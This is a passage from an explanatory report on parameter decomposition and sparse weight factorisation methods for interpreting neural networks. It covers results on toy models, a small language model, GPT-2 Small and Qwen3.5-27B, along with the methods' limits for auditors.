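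Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output for a given input. It keeps only the components with the largest contributions and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours low-rank components.

The researchers tested the method on small networks where the right answer is known. One, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in a pentagon arrangement using two hidden units. The method found one component per feature, each pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 11% too small. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. So the method can separate features that share units, which deleting single weights cannot do.

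The method was too expensive for larger networks, because every component took as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only when researchers chose the number of active components well, and in a real network nobody knows that number. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one, and trained small networks to predict how much each piece matters on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by

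g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training keeps the output close to the original despite these random changes, and also pushes every g towards zero. Sparse variational dropout similarly uses noise to find out which weights a network can do without, but it makes one decision for all inputs, whereas here the decision depends on the input.

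This method recovered the five features with almost exactly the right sizes. On the network with 100 functions, the earlier method had split the output weights into about 100 components, one for each function, but the new one found a single mechanism made of 50 pieces that are active together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of the number of active components. Their own method also split the output weights into about 100 pieces when they made the penalty on g too strong. In a real network, where nobody knows the right answer, an auditor could easily mistake such an artefact for a mechanism.

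### Decomposing a language model

The later version by Bushnaq and colleagues, which uses an adversary to choose what to remove, found about 10,000 active pieces in a small language model, which needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests the count reflects something in the model. By contrast, transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were allowed.

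Some of the pieces are easy to describe. One in the attention layers responds to "it", and another to words such as "and" and "or". Attention to the preceding tokens depended mainly on one pair of pieces. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. The pair was spread over several attention heads, so an auditor who examined one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism.

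The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the pieces the method marked as needed raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the predictions. After 20 search steps, the altered predictions differed from the originals by 0.83 nats on average, and after 160 steps by 25 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much resistance to such attacks is enough.

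Bushnaq and colleagues also found signs that a single piece sometimes took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was positive and the other when it was negative. The shared unit in the four-weight example has the same problem, and splitting it into one component for a and another for b would not stop the two from cancelling. They traced how strongly the pieces influence each other, but have not yet worked out in general how the pieces combine in the network's nonlinear functions, so their explanations cannot replace the network's own computation.

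As a modest test of practical use, the researchers edited one piece of the model so that it would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same aim with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen the task because it suited their method.

These decompositions make each explanation shorter, but not necessarily the description of the whole model. The 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million. Each explanation is shorter because it needs only about 2% of the pieces for each token. Which 2% depends on the token, so unlike a weight that ARD has set to zero, a piece that is irrelevant on every text an auditor has examined may still matter on another.

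### Sparse factors

Sparse Weight Decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, puts fixed zeros into the pieces themselves. To find the two sparse matrices A and B that replace a weight matrix W, the program tries to

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K non-zero weights in A and B together

where h is the list of activations entering the matrix on a sample of text. The program improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats.

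When the researchers replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, the new version needed less than 1% as much text as transcoders or a form of parameter decomposition to reach the same loss. It also gave circuits with fewer connections on all four tasks they tested. Replacing one matrix in the larger Qwen3.5-27B showed the same advantage. The researchers also tried two factorisations that reproduce the matrix exactly but use dense factors. Both needed more connections, so the benefit came from the zeros in the factors rather than from factorisation alone.

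The choice of text also affects the result. Yan and colleagues tried a version that uses no text and keeps AB as close as possible to W. At 75% sparsity, its weight error was smaller than the standard version's (37% versus 42%), but its predictions were worse. The standard version fits its limited number of weights to the activations that occur in the sample, which improves average performance but may leave larger errors on unusual inputs.

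It is much less certain whether the units between A and B are readable. For a task that involves choosing a later year, the researchers examined six of the highest-ranked units. They looked at the texts that activated each unit most and judged that four of the units were related to numbers, quantities or measurements. They did not test whether other people could use these labels to predict the model's behaviour. They also found that some units interact strongly through the layer's nonlinear function, so describing each one separately may not be enough.

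Yan and colleagues caution that the units are not unique. A different sample of text, starting point or limit on the number of weights could produce different units, and a circuit is not guaranteed to cover rare cases that matter for safety. Zero weights rule out a connection on any input in the replacement, but not in the original model.
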